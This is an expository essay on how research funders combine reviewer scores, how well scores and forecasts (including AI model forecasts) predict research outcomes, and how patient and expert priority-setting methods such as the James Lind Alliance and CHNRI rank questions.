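A funder could instead treat disagreement as a point in a project's favour, on the theory that a radical idea will split opinion. Carson and colleagues tested whether scientists would do this. They gave each of 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants four sets of four projects to rank for funding. Each project had a title and abstract from a real grant and 30 invented reviewer scores, along with the average and spread of those scores.

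A project's average score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased a scientist's chance of choosing the project by 18 percentage points, while the same increase in the variance of its scores added 1.8 points. Scientists were willing to accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance. They favored higher variance when picking their first and second choices, but not when deciding which project to put last.

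This gives a simple rule for ranking, with 9 as the best score:

adjusted score = average + 0.1 × variance

The steady project has no variance, so its adjusted score remains 7.0. The divisive project's scores differ from their average of 6.8 by 2.2 three times, by −2.8 and by −3.8. The squares of these differences add up to 36.8, and dividing by five gives a variance of 7.36. Its adjusted score is 6.8 + 0.74 = 7.54, which puts it first. (Some statisticians would divide by four, which gives 7.72 and the same order.)

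Carson and colleagues applied the scientists' preferences to four sets of scores, including those from Pier's panels and Lane's two competitions. This changed 4% to 6% of funding decisions, or about 10% when they used the preferences of scientists who knew the project's field well. Using these preferences would have changed a winner in each of Lane's competitions. It would also help to break ties, such as the one in Pier's data among five applications near the top that all averaged 7 but had variances from 0.7 to 4.7.

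In a second experiment, another 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten, then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop a project on which reviewers disagreed. When they had money for a fifth project instead, they showed no particular preference for such projects. Budget cuts therefore hurt divisive projects more than budget increases helped them.

Some funders give reviewers a "golden ticket", which lets one person get a proposal funded over the others' objections, partly because they think low scores count too heavily. Carson and colleagues found little sign that they do. Replacing a 5 with a 1 hurt a project about as much as replacing a 5 with a 9 helped it. Lane's evaluators did react more strongly to low scores, but they were defending their own judgments, whereas Carson's scientists were looking at strangers' scores.

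A funder would need to fix the rule's weaknesses before using it. With five reviewers, much of the variance is chance, but it still raises a project's score. The adjusted score can also rise when a critic marks a project lower. If four reviewers give a 9 and a critic gives a 3, the adjusted score is 8.38, but if the critic gives a 1, it is 8.42. This happens because once a mark is more than five points below the average, lowering it further adds more to the variance bonus than it takes off the average. A cap on the bonus would prevent this.

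The rule's ranking can also change when reviewers revise their scores after seeing each other's. If the divisive project's reviewers revise as in the earlier example, its variance drops to 4.5 and its adjusted score to 6.98, just behind the steady project. With the smaller revisions that Lane found among mid-range scores, the divisive project stays ahead at 7.10. A funder that wants to learn from disagreement should keep the scores reviewers gave before they saw anyone else's.

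### Whether divisive projects turn out better

Carson's experiments show what scientists prefer, but not whether their choices would produce better research. The projects had invented scores, and nobody followed them up. Only 9% of the scientists whom Carson and colleagues contacted finished the exercise, and those who favour bold research may have been more likely to take part.

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, counted citations to papers from the 227 applications, out of 2,063 submitted, that won funding through the American Institute of Biological Sciences between 1999 and 2006. Applications with better average scores earned more citations, and the best-scoring ones earned about twice the average for their field and year. Disagreement among reviewers made no difference to the number of citations. Citation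 counts also varied no more among applications that divided reviewers, as they should have if disagreement were a sign of high risk and high reward.

This is evidence against a general bonus for disagreement, but it is hardly relevant to applications that only one reviewer loved. Disagreement in the sample was strongly correlated with the worst score an application received (0.80) and almost uncorrelated with the best (0.05), so in nearly every divisive application, most reviewers were pleased and at least one was not. An application that one reviewer loved and the rest disliked would have had too low an average to win funding, so Barnett and colleagues had no results for it.

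They also point out that reviewers disagree for different reasons. If reviewers disagree about the methods, the study may not work. If they disagree about how much the goal matters, one of them may have seen a possibility that the others missed, and the return could be large. A funder can tell these cases apart only by keeping the scores for importance and feasibility separate and checking which scores the reviewers disagree on.

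## How well scores and expert forecasts predict results

Better ways of combining reviewers' scores are useful only if the scores help predict results. Reviewers can agree about a proposal, or disagree for good reasons, without any of them knowing whether the research will succeed.

### Why foresight is hard to check

Any test of how well reviewers predict results has little data on the ideas that funders rejected. Some rejected applicants find money elsewhere, but they are probably the stronger ones. A grant also pays for staff and equipment, so funded teams would publish more than rejected ones even if the panel had chosen at random. Most studies therefore compare only funded grants and check whether those with excellent scores did better than those with good ones.

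Most studies also measure success by counting citations, which well-known scientists attract partly because they are well known, a pattern that sociologists call the Matthew effect. If reviewers and citing scientists both favour famous applicants, the reviewers will appear to have foresight. Judging proposals by their outcomes can also be unfair. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reasonable idea for a vaccine that its developers had to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

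In machine learning, public leaderboards partly make up for the missing results because they record how competing methods performed on the same test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses them to build pairs of ideas with a known winner. But ideas that failed before publication never appear on a leaderboard.

### The dispute over NIH scores

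In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the peer-review percentiles of 137,215 R01 grants, funded by NIH between 1980 and 2008, with the papers published in the five years after approval, citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents. Grants with percentiles about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) had, on average, 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%.

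These figures adjust for the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, experience and institution. When Li and Agha compared grants from the same panel and year without these adjustments, the gap in citations was about 20%. Applicants' records therefore explain roughly a quarter of that gap, and reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

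Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed only the 102,740 grants from the same data with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH rarely funds applications with worse percentiles. Within this range, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better percentile about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible, 17% received no citations.

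Both results can hold because a weak signal can matter over many decisions. Fang and colleagues found that each percentile point was worth 9.6 citations, so a grant at the 5th percentile would earn 96 more on average than one at the 15th. The standard deviation of citations across Li and Agha's grants was 574, so a difference of 96 is almost invisible when comparing two grants but quite clear when comparing thousands. If NIH could afford only half of the grants in this range, either team's estimate of what a point is worth implies that funding the better-scoring half would bring in roughly 10% to 15% more citations than choosing half by lottery, a real gain but a smaller one than most applicants might expect.

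Fang and colleagues concluded that most grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles were indistinguishable by citations, and that only those at the 2nd percentile or better stood clearly above the rest. They proposed that reviewers identify the top 20% and that NIH choose among them by lot or according to its programme priorities. Their test was too weak to show that the grants were indistinguishable. It compared bands one percentile point wide, each with about 4,900 grants, and the difference between two neighbouring bands has a standard error of about 12 citations. The test would therefore usually miss a steady decline of 9.6 citations per band. The decline may also be uneven, with the top few bands accounting for much of the average slope.

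Li and Agha's results also suggest that scores are most informative at the very top. Grants near the 0th percentile produced about 0.05 more papers among the most-cited 0.1% than grants near the 10th, which doubles the usual number. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. Accuracy at the top matters more now that, by DrugMonkey's account, NIH funds nearly everything only down to the 4th percentile. But most of the panels in these data scored in steps of 0.1 from 1.0 to 5.0. Today's reviewers choose from only nine whole numbers, so they may separate the best applications less finely.

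Some of the remaining link between scores and citations may not reflect foresight. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while growing competition meant that newer grants had better percentiles. Li and Agha largely avoid this problem by comparing grants within the same panel and year. But these comparisons don't account for the fact that NIH often cuts the budgets of grants it funds despite a poor score, and a smaller budget may lead to fewer papers.

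About 1% of the grants Li and Agha studied had percentiles worse than 50, so NIH staff must have made an exception to fund them. These grants did better than their scores suggested. Staff evidently found some strong projects that panels had ranked low, though nobody knows how many others they missed.

### Forecasting experiments

Companies ask online crowds to predict sales, and some people make forecasts for AI safety grants. Experiments test foresight more cleanly because researchers can try every option the forecasters considered.

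DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which offered different payments or other kinds of motivation. DellaVigna and Pope gave 208 academics the results of three versions and asked them to predict the average points for the other 15.

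The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of only five academics brought a large improvement in accuracy. Full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and neither citations nor experience of the topic improved accuracy.

Students and online workers were worse than the academics at guessing the number of points, but just as good at ranking the versions. In each group, a typical individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one. Averaging forecasts raised this to 0.83 for the academics and 0.95 for the online workers. Someone choosing among options of equal cost mainly needs the ranking, so in this case a crowd of non-experts would have served as well as a panel of academics.

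DellaVigna and Pope's result may not carry over to grant proposals. Predicting how people will act when paid to press keys takes much less specialist knowledge than judging whether ice at the South Pole is clear enough for a telescope. DellaVigna and Pope think experts may do better where technical or institutional detail matters. Their forecasters also spent only a few minutes on the task.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a wider range of studies. It uses 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results, from a website that collects predictions before results come out. Forecasters overestimated effects, but their average was again a good guide to which effects were larger. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the particular field made no difference. Confident forecasters were less accurate. A few people forecast well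 across many studies, which suggests that a funder could find good judges by recording reviewers' predictions and checking them later.

### Predicting which findings replicate

Researchers can also ask people to predict whether a published finding will replicate, or hold up when the study is repeated with new data. Mody and 33 co-authors tested two ways of collecting such predictions for the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. People were right 76% of the time with one method and 78% with the other. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the findings in a related project replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Both accuracy figures come from whichever measure performed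 best, so they slightly overstate how well people predicted.

Another approach is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price serves as a probability. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports that market prices were highly predictive but too optimistic in a sample of 70 studies. Forecasters of replication have an advantage over grant reviewers because they can see the finished paper, including its sample size and the strength of its result.

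Software has been worse at predicting which findings will replicate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability*, found that their automated methods couldn't distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest, scoring teams by the average squared difference between their predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and a team that always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the first round, none of ten teams beat 0.25 on 132 findings. The organisers then released the outcomes for teams to train on, and in the second round all 15 teams beat 0.25 on 130 new findings.

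The improvement was modest, and the organisers still want scores below 0.20. Seven of the 15 teams were new, so the released outcomes may not explain all of the improvement. But the teams had a list of earlier cases with known outcomes, which grant reviewers rarely get.

### Creators and managers

Reviewers of new ideas may need a different kind of experience from reviewers of familiar ones. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how audiences would respond to new acts, then showed the acts to 13,248 people. Each professional watched ten videos and predicted how much viewers would like, share and financially support them, according to Lee's (2016) article for Stanford's business school.

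People who create acts predicted the success of other creators' novel acts better than managers did, but they overrated their own. Managers tended to undervalue novel acts relative to conventional ones, even though most managers had once been creators. People who did both jobs were more accurate than those who only managed. Some novel acts did badly, but several of the biggest successes were highly novel, and creators were better at spotting them.

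Berg thinks the difference between creators and managers comes from how they spend their time. Creators look for unusual combinations that might work, whereas managers compare ideas with what has worked before. In a laboratory experiment, Berg randomly assigned people either to invent product ideas or to write criteria for judging them. Those who invented ideas were more likely to rank the best of four other products first. However, the best product was also highly novel, so a preference for novelty would have produced the same result as better judgment.

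Grant panels already consist largely of active scientists judging other people's proposals, the arrangement that worked best in the circus study. Yet the specialists in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment were stricter than outsiders. Writing comments against a list of criteria may make a working scientist judge like a manager, although nobody has tested this on a grant panel. The circus acts were also finished performances for a popular audience, whereas grant proposals describe untested ideas.

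### What AI systems predict well and badly

AI systems can now forecast some research results better than simple rules do. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models economists' preregistered study plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. To prevent the models from recalling the answers, Vivalt used results published after their training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero.

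The models' ranges also contained the true result about as often as they should have, and a wide range usually meant that the effect was harder to predict. This would help a funder decide which questions need a study. If a model can forecast a result closely, the study may add little, and Vivalt asks whether economists should be attempting more ambitious projects. A few papers accounted for much of the error, so accuracy on a typical study is a poor guide to accuracy on the exceptions.

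In an earlier paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to imagine how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and equalled or beat those of human forecasters.

Models have done much worse in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were better at judging which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated the question.

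The models in that test included GPT-5.2 and others from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The questions were also harder than those in economics, where most effects are small and a cautious forecast is rarely far off. The experts judged their own limits well, unlike the overconfident forecasters in DellaVigna and Vivalt's study. One possible reason is that it is easier to judge whether anyone could predict a result than whether one's own prediction is right.

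In AI research, models can now choose experiments better than some experts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. A model or a human expert proposed each experiment, and a separate AI system wrote the code and ran it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt in less than half the computing time, though the estimate is rough, ranging from 13% to 77% less time.

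Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four problems, models lost about half their efficiency, although four problems are too few to be sure. None of the 540 model solutions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human solutions, so 40 hours on one graphics processor may be too little for an invention. The most important limitation is that the researchers supplied the problems, so a model that is good at choosing the next experiment may still be poor at choosing an agenda.

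Few studies have used models to rank grant proposals, and they measure agreement with reviewers instead of later success. Thelwall and colleagues ran six small and medium-sized models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. They averaged several scores for each application and compared the rankings with the experts'. The table shows the average rank correlation between two human judges, and between a human judge and the best model, Gemma 3 27B.

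| Judges | Agreement with one another | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Panel members | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The model was nearly as close to a typical outside reviewer as another reviewer would have been, but it was far from matching a panel member. Panel members see the reviewers' scores before giving their own, which probably raises their agreement. The model also read only two sections of each application and was much weaker than today's leading systems. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström (2026) found that the same model had a correlation of 0.33 with experts on old Swedish proposals, about half the agreement between reviewers.

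Thelwall and colleagues suggest that scores from language models could help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The funder La Caixa already uses language models this way, with people checking for mistakes. A model that agreed perfectly with reviewers would repeat their errors, including any penalty for novelty.

### Screening out and picking winners

A score that is too weak to find the best project can still help remove poor ones. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the eventual value of projects, and both follow bell curves. This is generous, since the correlation among the top-scoring NIH grants was about 0.09. The table shows how many of the most valuable tenth of projects a funder would lose under two policies.

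| Policy | Lost if the funder chose at random | Lost using the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the lowest-scoring third | 33% | 16% |
| Fund only the highest-scoring tenth | 90% | 78% |

Rejecting the bottom third by score loses half as many of the best projects as rejecting a third at random, and it saves reviewers a good deal of work. Funding only the top tenth finds about twice as many of the best projects as chance would, but still misses nearly four out of five. The scores are equally informative in both cases, but picking out the top tenth is much harder.

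The evidence that reviewers can screen out bad proposals is indirect. Reviewers agree much better about weak proposals than about strong ones, but nobody has followed the weak ones to see what they would have produced. Among funded grants, Li and Agha found that scores helped identify highly cited work but did not help avoid rarely cited work. A panel may well be right to reject a proposal with a broken method, because the flaw is visible in the proposal. It has much less reason for confidence when it rejects one as unlikely to matter, because that judgment is a forecast, and a mistaken forecast does the most harm when the proposal is a long shot.

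## When patients, practitioners and the public set the questions

Patients, carers and nurses may know better than a grant panel whether answering a question would matter. Two procedures for using this knowledge are especially common in health research, and their designers disagree about who should score the questions.

### From an open survey to a top ten

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative that began in 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten questions about a condition that most need research. It calls each exercise a priority setting partnership. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (Crocker, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that there have been more than 150.

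The James Lind Alliance's *Guidebook* (2021) describes a 12- to 18-month procedure run by a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, chaired by a neutral adviser. Drug companies can't take part, and researchers who don't treat patients can't vote, because both groups already have ways to influence what gets studied.

The steering group begins with an open survey asking what people would like research to find out. The number of replies has ranged from 369 for childhood disability to more than 2,500 for type 2 diabetes. Most replies aren't research questions, so an information specialist groups similar ones and writes a summary question for each group. In the partnership on mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, people praised internet support groups, visits from their doctor and having someone to phone. The specialist turned these comments into a question about whether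 weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety. None of the sample replies in the *Guidebook* mentions chemotherapy or a weekly call. The *Guidebook* calls this work "interpretative and subjective" and tells steering groups to check it closely.

The specialist then looks for existing answers. A question stays on the list if no reliable systematic review from the past three years answers it, or if such a review concludes that the answer is still uncertain. A systematic review gathers and compares all the studies on a question. Answered questions come off the list, although they can show that patients or doctors haven't heard the answer. The psoriasis partnership made two videos explaining some of these answers.

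Lists of more than about 70 questions are hard to vote on, so some steering groups shorten them first. Before removing questions that only one or two people had raised, the dementia partnership asked a charity's helpline staff which of those questions mattered to people unlikely to answer a survey. The stillbirth partnership gave lower priority to questions that came from one person or one kind of respondent.

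In the interim ranking, members of a second, usually larger group of patients, carers and clinicians each choose ten questions. If they put them in order, a first choice earns ten points and a tenth choice earns one. Organisers rank the questions separately for patients and for clinicians, give each question points for its position in each ranking, and add the two. A thousand clinicians therefore can't outvote fifty patients. The James Lind Alliance advises against asking people to rate every question for importance, because the averages come out too close together to be useful.

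Adding patients' and clinicians' rankings together favours questions that both groups rank fairly high over questions that only one group ranks near the top. On a list of 60 questions, where first place earns 60 points and last place earns one, a question that patients rank 1st and clinicians rank 30th gets 60 + 31 = 91 points. A question that both groups rank 14th gets 47 + 47 = 94. The type 2 diabetes partnership abandoned its combined ranking because the two groups' priorities differed so much. It took each group's top ten to the workshop instead, plus another question that respondents from ethnic minorities had ranked highly.

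The final workshop brings together 12 to 30 people to discuss 20 to 30 questions. Participants rank the questions at home, then work in three small groups, each with a neutral facilitator and a mixture of patients and clinicians. Each group ranks all the questions, and the facilitators add up each question's positions across the groups. Participants then move to different groups and rank the questions again, starting from the combined ranking. Finally, all the participants together settle the top ten. The James Lind Alliance accepts that different people on a different day could reach a different result.

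### Scoring ideas with the CHNRI method

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed its method in 2005 and 2006 with World Bank funding. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) explains that its designers dropped discussion because they thought the managers of a Delphi exercise, or a few people with strong opinions, could sway everyone else. In a CHNRI exercise, experts email their scores without conferring. Governments, funders and international agencies have used the method in more than 200 published studies, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* (2026).

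The organisers first define the context: the population, the disease, the region, the deadline for results and the funder's attitude to risk. Experts then propose ideas, and the organisers merge duplicates. In an exercise on childhood pneumonia, 45 researchers suggested more than 500 ideas, which became 158 questions (Rudan, *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015*).

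The experts judge every idea against five standard criteria, though organisers may change them. For each criterion an expert answers 1 for yes, 0 for no or 0.5 for "informed but undecided", or leaves a blank if they don't know enough to judge. The score for a criterion is the average of the answers, ignoring blanks. The research priority score (RPS) is the average of the five:

RPS = (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅) / 5

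Suppose five experts score two ideas for reducing deaths from childhood diarrhoea. One is a study of how to get an existing treatment to more villages, and the other is the development of a new vaccine.

| Criterion | What the expert judges | Delivery study | New vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Can research answer the question ethically? | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 = 100% | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 = 70% |
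| Effectiveness | Could the answer lead to something that works? | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 = 90% | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 = 50% |
| Deliverability | Could health services provide it, and would people accept it? | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 = 80% | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, blank = 50% |
| Potential impact | Could it reduce the disease substantially? | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 = 70% | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 = 100% |
| Equity | Would it reach the most vulnerable? | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 = 90% | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 = 30% |
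| **Priority score** | | **86%** | **60%** |

Organisers also report the average expert agreement (AEA). For each criterion they divide the number of experts who gave the most common answer by the number of experts, N, and then average the results:

AEA = (1/5) × Σ (experts giving the most common answer / N)

For the vaccine this is (3 + 3 + 2 + 5 + 3) / 25 = 64%, and for the delivery study it is 76%. The measure gives the same score to three yeses and two undecided answers as to three yeses and two noes, though the second group disagrees much more. The 2024 paper *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* uses a newer measure based on how the answers spread across all the options, but it also doesn't account for how far apart the options are.

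Funders, patients or the public can change the result by giving some criteria more weight. In the example, the vaccine comes first only if potential impact carries more than 57% of the total weight. Some organisers leave the weights equal because they have no evidence for different weights, as in *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Mortality and Morbidity of Childhood Diarrhoeal Disease*.

### How many raters, and which ones

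In another paper from the same series as Rudan's, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) examined how many experts a CHNRI exercise needs, using the scores that 91 experts had given to 205 ideas about newborn health. For each group size from 15 to 90, they drew 1,000 random samples from those experts and counted how many of each sample's top 20 ideas were also in the full group's top 20. About two ideas would have matched by chance alone.

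With 15 experts, the typical overlap was 12 ideas out of 20. It reached 15 with 55 experts and barely rose after that. The ranking of all 205 ideas settled sooner, and with 45 experts its correlation with the full group's ranking was 0.95. Yoshida and colleagues concluded that 45 to 55 experts are enough. By that standard, many early exercises were too small. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) reports that the first national exercise, in South Africa, used six experts, and that five that the World Health Organization (WHO) ran on the main causes of child death used between 13 and 45.

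A settled ranking may still be wrong. The samples all came from the same 91 people, so the test shows only when adding more raters of the same kind stops changing the list. The choice of raters mattered more than their number. Experts in low- and middle-income countries gave the typical idea 72 points out of 100, while those in rich countries gave it 57. On equity, the scores were 72 and 48. Researchers and the other participants, such as health workers and programme managers, shared only ten of their top 20 ideas. Two hundred experts from rich countries would therefore produce a very stable list, but experts elsewhere might disagree with it.

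The pandemic exercise also compared its 42 experts' priorities with ChatGPT's and reported that the model helped to confirm them. This is weak confirmation, because the model presumably learned from literature that those experts and their colleagues wrote.

### Whether participants want different research

The alliance's founders drew on a 2000 study of knee osteoarthritis by Tallon and colleagues. Most published treatment studies tested drugs, but patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for more drug trials. They wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery, and ways to learn about and cope with the condition.

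Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*. They classified the 126 treatments in the priorities of the first 14 partnerships and compared them with the treatments in random samples of trials that recruited in the UK and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The table gives their corrected figures.

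| Type of treatment | Partnership priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostic tests | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything else, including exercise, psychological therapy, education and diet | 59% | 32% | 3% |

The fairest comparison is with the non-commercial trials, since companies mostly test what they hope to sell. Drugs were about twice as common in those trials as in the partnerships' priorities. The real gap may be smaller, because Crowe and colleagues put any priority that named no specific treatment, such as how to reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, into the last row, even though the answer could turn out to be a drug. The trial register also excludes other kinds of research, which could include some work on non-drug treatments.

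Crowe and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch. The first is that some questions may never occur to researchers. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much support. A funder later paid for a trial of them. The second is that drug trials are usually easier to design, run and interpret than trials of exercise or psychological therapy, so researchers' preferences may partly reflect feasibility, which patients had no reason to consider.

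Funders don't necessarily share researchers' priorities either. In 2009 the WHO presented the 50 top-ranked ideas from its five exercises to a meeting of funders. Sixteen funder representatives ranked the ideas by how likely their agencies were to pay for them and divided an imaginary $100 among them. The average share ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. Rudan writes that the funders often disagreed with the researchers and with one another.

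### What became of the priorities

Partnerships and CHNRI panels usually have no money to spend, so someone else takes the last of the four steps, deciding what gets funded. Evidence about that step is thin. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) found few studies of what happens after a top ten comes out, and interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships. Interviews can help explain why some priorities fare better than others, but they can't show what share won funding. Crowe and colleagues say that some charities commissioned research on their partnerships' priorities, and that some partnerships did much better than others. Rudan expects CHNRI's influence on funding decisions to remain difficult to trace.

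A few groups have revisited old priority lists. For *Paediatric pneumonia research priorities in the context of COVID-19* (2022), 108 experts started with 83 topics based on a 2011 list and added 121 new ones. They scored each topic for importance and for whether research had already answered it. They kept 101 of the 204, but topics could be dropped as either unimportant or already answered, so the total doesn't show how many had been answered.

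The most detailed retrospective comes from conservation science. In 2008 a workshop of scientists and practitioners, most of them from organisations in Western Europe and North America, voted on a list of 100 questions whose answers would do most for the world's biodiversity. By July 2016, 229 publications had cited the list, 70 of them to justify research on one of its topics. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues asked 222 people to score ten random questions each to find out which still mattered, and counted the review articles on each question since 2009 to estimate research effort.

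The correlation between relevance and effort was only 0.29. Jucker and colleagues called a question a knowledge gap if its relevance was above average and its effort below average, and found 21 of them. About 25 questions would have met that definition if relevance and effort had been unrelated, so research had followed perceived relevance only slightly more closely than chance would predict. Many of the gaps concerned freshwater ecosystems, how society shapes people's relationship with nature, and whether conservation projects work. Review articles show that people studied a question but don't establish that they answered it. The study also can't show whether the list attracted any research, because it didn't compare the listed questions with ones the workshop had rejected.

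Respondents gave higher relevance scores to topics they knew well. Questions about new technology, such as nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms, scored lowest for both familiarity and relevance. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators who were close to a topic scored proposals lower, but they were looking for flaws in specific plans, whereas the conservationists were judging how much a broad question mattered. A specialist may think a field is very important and still find most proposals in it weak. If so, a vote on broad questions will tend to favour established fields over new ones, even though specialists might score individual proposals in those fields harshly.

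### Legitimacy and knowledge of need

*Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research*, a systematic review from 2020, describes two arguments for participation. The first is that people who bear the burden of a disease have a right to help decide what research is done on it. This argument holds even if they choose no better than scientists would. The second, which depends on evidence, is that patients' knowledge of real problems makes the results more likely to be used in practice, so the money achieves more.

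Participation can improve a research portfolio by identifying neglected questions, which scoring by scientists can't easily do. A modest question that nobody is studying can be worth more than a more ambitious one that fifty teams are working on. Asthma patients identified such a question when they asked for research on breathing exercises. It was a good bet because, unlike a long shot, a trial was likely to produce a usable answer, and few others were looking for one.

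Rudan argues in *Editor's view* (2024) that experts rather than lay people should do the scoring when there are many competing ideas. The main evidence comes from experiments on factual knowledge, which is different from judging what will matter. When DellaVigna and Pope asked people to predict experimental results, online workers ranked the options as well as academics did. Who should score probably depends on the criterion, since an epidemiologist is better placed to judge whether a question is answerable, but a mother in a village without a clinic may be a better judge of whether anyone would use the result.

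Neither method has been shown to meet the first requirement of a good priority-setting process, that the ideas it ranks higher turn out better. Rudan and Sheikh (2025), in *Ideometrics*, still list the effect on later outcomes, such as the quality of the funded research, among the things researchers could measure.

### What happens to long shots

CHNRI's answerability criterion puts long shots at only a limited disadvantage, since an idea that every expert thought unanswerable would lose 20 points out of 100. In the newborn exercise, the typical idea scored 76 for answerability and only 42 for potential impact, so doubts about impact lowered scores far more.

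The WHO's exercise on childhood diarrhoea suggests that a near deadline can count against new treatments and vaccines. *Setting Research Priorities To Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Diarrhoea by 2015* (Fontaine, Kosek and colleagues, 2009) reports the scores of 154 research ideas. Entirely new treatments and vaccines made up 4 of the top 31 and 18 of the bottom 31. Low-scoring ideas mostly did badly because experts saw little or no chance that they could reduce deaths by 2015, six years away. A vaccine that needed ten years would have scored almost nothing for impact, however many lives it saved afterwards.

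Fontaine and colleagues deny any systematic bias because ideas of every type ranked among both the best and the worst. That is weak evidence, since a biased method could still rank a few new treatments highly. Their better argument is that the deadline was appropriate. Diarrhoea was killing nearly two million children a year, and cheap existing treatments weren't reaching them. They thought high-risk research made more sense for chronic diseases that people could already control through diet and lifestyle. They also wanted long-term investment in vaccines to continue alongside the research at the top of their list, so they didn't intend the ranking as a complete portfolio.

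A longer deadline would not remove the problem, because CHNRI's answers cap the payoff a scorer can record, just as a 1-to-5 scale does. If we treat the first three scores in the worked example as probabilities that the research succeeds at each stage, the vaccine has a 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 17.5% chance of passing all three, and the delivery study has a 72% chance. The vaccine is then the better bet if it would save more than about four times as many lives as the delivery study, but a yes for impact doesn't show whether it would.

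The James Lind Alliance asks voters to choose the questions they think most important, and has no criterion for whether an answer is within reach. Unusual ideas are more likely to disappear before the vote, when a steering group drops questions that few people raised, or after it, when adding up rankings rewards questions that both groups quite like. Editing can also make an idea vaguer. One mesothelioma patient asked whether doctors could stimulate the immune system to fight the cancer. The specialist merged this with questions about vitamins, nutrition and acupuncture into one about whether boosting the immune system helps patients. A researcher could answer that with a trial of multivitamins or of a drug like ipilimumab. The alliance says that its top tens mark out important areas and that researchers and funders should write the precise questions later, so an ordinary grant panel chooses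 between the safe study and the long shot.

CHNRI's defenders make a similar reply. Rudan calls it a misconception that the method tells funders where to invest. He compares its results to published information about listed companies, which investors use to build their own portfolios. A funder can also say at the outset that it wants high-risk ideas, and organisers ask experts for "discovery" research, meaning work towards entirely new treatments, so that such ideas get onto the list.

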